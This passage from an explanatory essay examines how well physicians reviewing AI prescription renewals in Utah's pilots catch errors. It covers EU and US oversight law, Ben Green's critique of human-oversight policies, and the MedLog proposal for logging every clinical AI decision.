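The arithmetic also depends on everything relevant to a case being visible on the day of the review. Some harms appear weeks or months later, such as a slow decline in kidney function or a disease that progresses under the wrong treatment. A physician who reads the AI's history and the patient's answers may correctly judge that the renewal looked reasonable even though it was a mistake.

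Missing information has the same effect. If a patient forgets to mention a recent hospital stay, it won't be in the AI's notes, and the physician who reads them won't know about it. Access to outside records is therefore important. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs whether Doctronic should need the health record from a patient's regular provider, comparing the advantages with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair for deciding whether the AI meets ordinary standards, but if ordinary renewals also miss information, a physician's agreement can't show that nothing was missed.

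Reviewers also tire, which can lower their sensitivity. If sensitivity fell to 40% during Nolla's second stage, the chance that reviewing its 500 patients would expose the rarer fault would drop from 55% to 33%. Retrospective review seems especially prone to this because the patient already has the drug and isn't waiting for the physician's signature.

Finally, the AI may change, because Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates to its clinical guidelines and for using patients' outcomes in its training. These changes may well improve it, but 250 successful cases with one version are weaker evidence about the next. A sensible rule would require full review again for at least the affected group of drugs after a substantial update.

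### What European and American law ask of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI, a category that includes many medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

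These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to August 2, 2028, and the date for most other high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

Awareness is a modest requirement, and a course on evaluating chatbots critically did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. It is stricter only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Utah's two-physician rule is similar.

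American law instead treats review as a reason to regulate software less. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device. To be exempt, the software must make recommendations to a health professional and let the professional independently review the basis for them, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. It also must not analyse medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The agency recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they validated it. In the same revision, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate.

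The exemption assumes that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will be able to judge it. The heatmaps in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues are a reason to doubt this. Software can let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, but only an experiment can show whether they use it to catch errors.

Neither Utah pilot fits the exemption easily. An AI that sends a prescription straight to a pharmacy is no longer advising a professional who makes the decision, and Nolla's AI also analyses photographs for a medical purpose. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before the launch, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. The Utah office responds to such concerns by saying that its agreements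 don't affect the FDA's authority. But the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they defer to wrong advice, override right advice and gain little from explanations. He argues that by assuming people can, the policies make it acceptable to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too risky. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person assigned to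 oversee the algorithm.

Green wrote about government decisions such as those in criminal justice and welfare, where the right answer is often disputed, so the first step may apply less strongly to medicine. Intensive-care physicians stopped most of the extreme doses in the simulated ward. But parts of Utah's arrangement fit the second step closely. The state defended its decision not to suspend Doctronic on the grounds that a physician reviewed each refill, without any measure of how many errors the physicians caught.

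Blame is harder to assign. Every prescription goes out under the name of a licensed physician, including those that no physician has read. Under Doctronic's agreement, the state promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of such a renewal. This is fair to the physician, who only lent a name, but it also means that the name on the bottle is no longer evidence that a professional judged the prescription and can lose a licence for judging it badly.

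Patients keep their right to sue, however, and the state requires the companies to carry insurance or insure themselves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which governs Nolla's pilot, forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm in its terms of service or implying in its advertising that the state endorses its product. Those terms keep responsibility with the company, as Green would want, but patients may still take the state's permission as a sign of safety.

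There is still a good case for keeping review. Imperfect reviewers catch some errors before prescriptions are issued, which spares patients from them. Review also produces evidence that Utah would otherwise lack, such as the finding that physicians disagreed with 9% of Doctronic's recommended renewals. Dropping the requirement wouldn't by itself keep a flawed AI off the market, and could instead leave the same AI running with nobody checking it.

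Green wants an agency to justify in advance why an algorithm is appropriate for a decision, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and present both to the public. Utah meets some of these requirements, since outside clinicians vet each proposal and the office publishes the agreements with their benchmarks, but it lacks evidence of how well the reviewing physicians catch errors. Gathering that evidence would cost little compared with running the pilots. If the physicians caught only a third of planted faults, the state would have a reason to change the review before relying on it further.

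### Logging every decision

A physician's sample is small but comes with a judgement on each case. A log is the reverse. It can cover every decision, but somebody has to decide what to look for in it. *A Global Log for Medical AI* (Noori, Rodman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format called MedLog, modelled on the logs that computer systems keep of their own activity. Each time a clinical AI runs, the software writes a record with nine fields:

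- a header that identifies the record;
- the model and its version;
- the user;
- the patient or other target;
- the inputs;
- intermediate material that the model produced or retrieved;
- the output;
- what happened afterwards;
- any feedback from users.

In MedLog's record of a risk model called BEACON, the model's risk scores fell as patients' laboratory results went stale. A patient could therefore appear to be getting safer only because time had passed without a new test. A doctor who saw one of the lower scores would have had no particular reason to object to it. The pattern appears only when someone compares many scores with the age of the results behind them.

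The pattern alone doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. Doctors order fewer tests for patients who are recovering, so an old result can be a sign of lower risk, as a missing oxygen measurement was in the Boston intensive-care data. To test whether the scores were wrong, an analyst would take patients with the same score and check whether those with old results later did worse than those with fresh ones. This comparison requires the field for what happened afterwards, which is the hardest to fill because the outcome may be in another hospital's records.

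Utah's pilots already have some of the records that expert review would need. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to log every decision point and to have a language model check all patient interactions. For pilots like Nolla's, outside auditors are to examine decision logs that the company has de-identified. In Europe, the AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations using them will have to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate a sudden reaction to a drug but may be too short for harms that build up over years of renewals.

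Complete logs require storage and risk exposing sensitive data, and MedLog allows organisations to record less about low-risk uses. Complete logs also help physicians use their time well, because an analyst can use them to choose which cases a physician reads. Suppose the fault that affects 0.2% of renewals occurs only in patients with no recent laboratory test, who make up 2% of the total, so that one in ten of those patients has a faulty renewal. A physician who reviewed a random sample of 50 renewals would have about an 8% chance of finding the fault. If an analyst used the log to select 50 patients without a recent test, the same physician would have a 98% chance.
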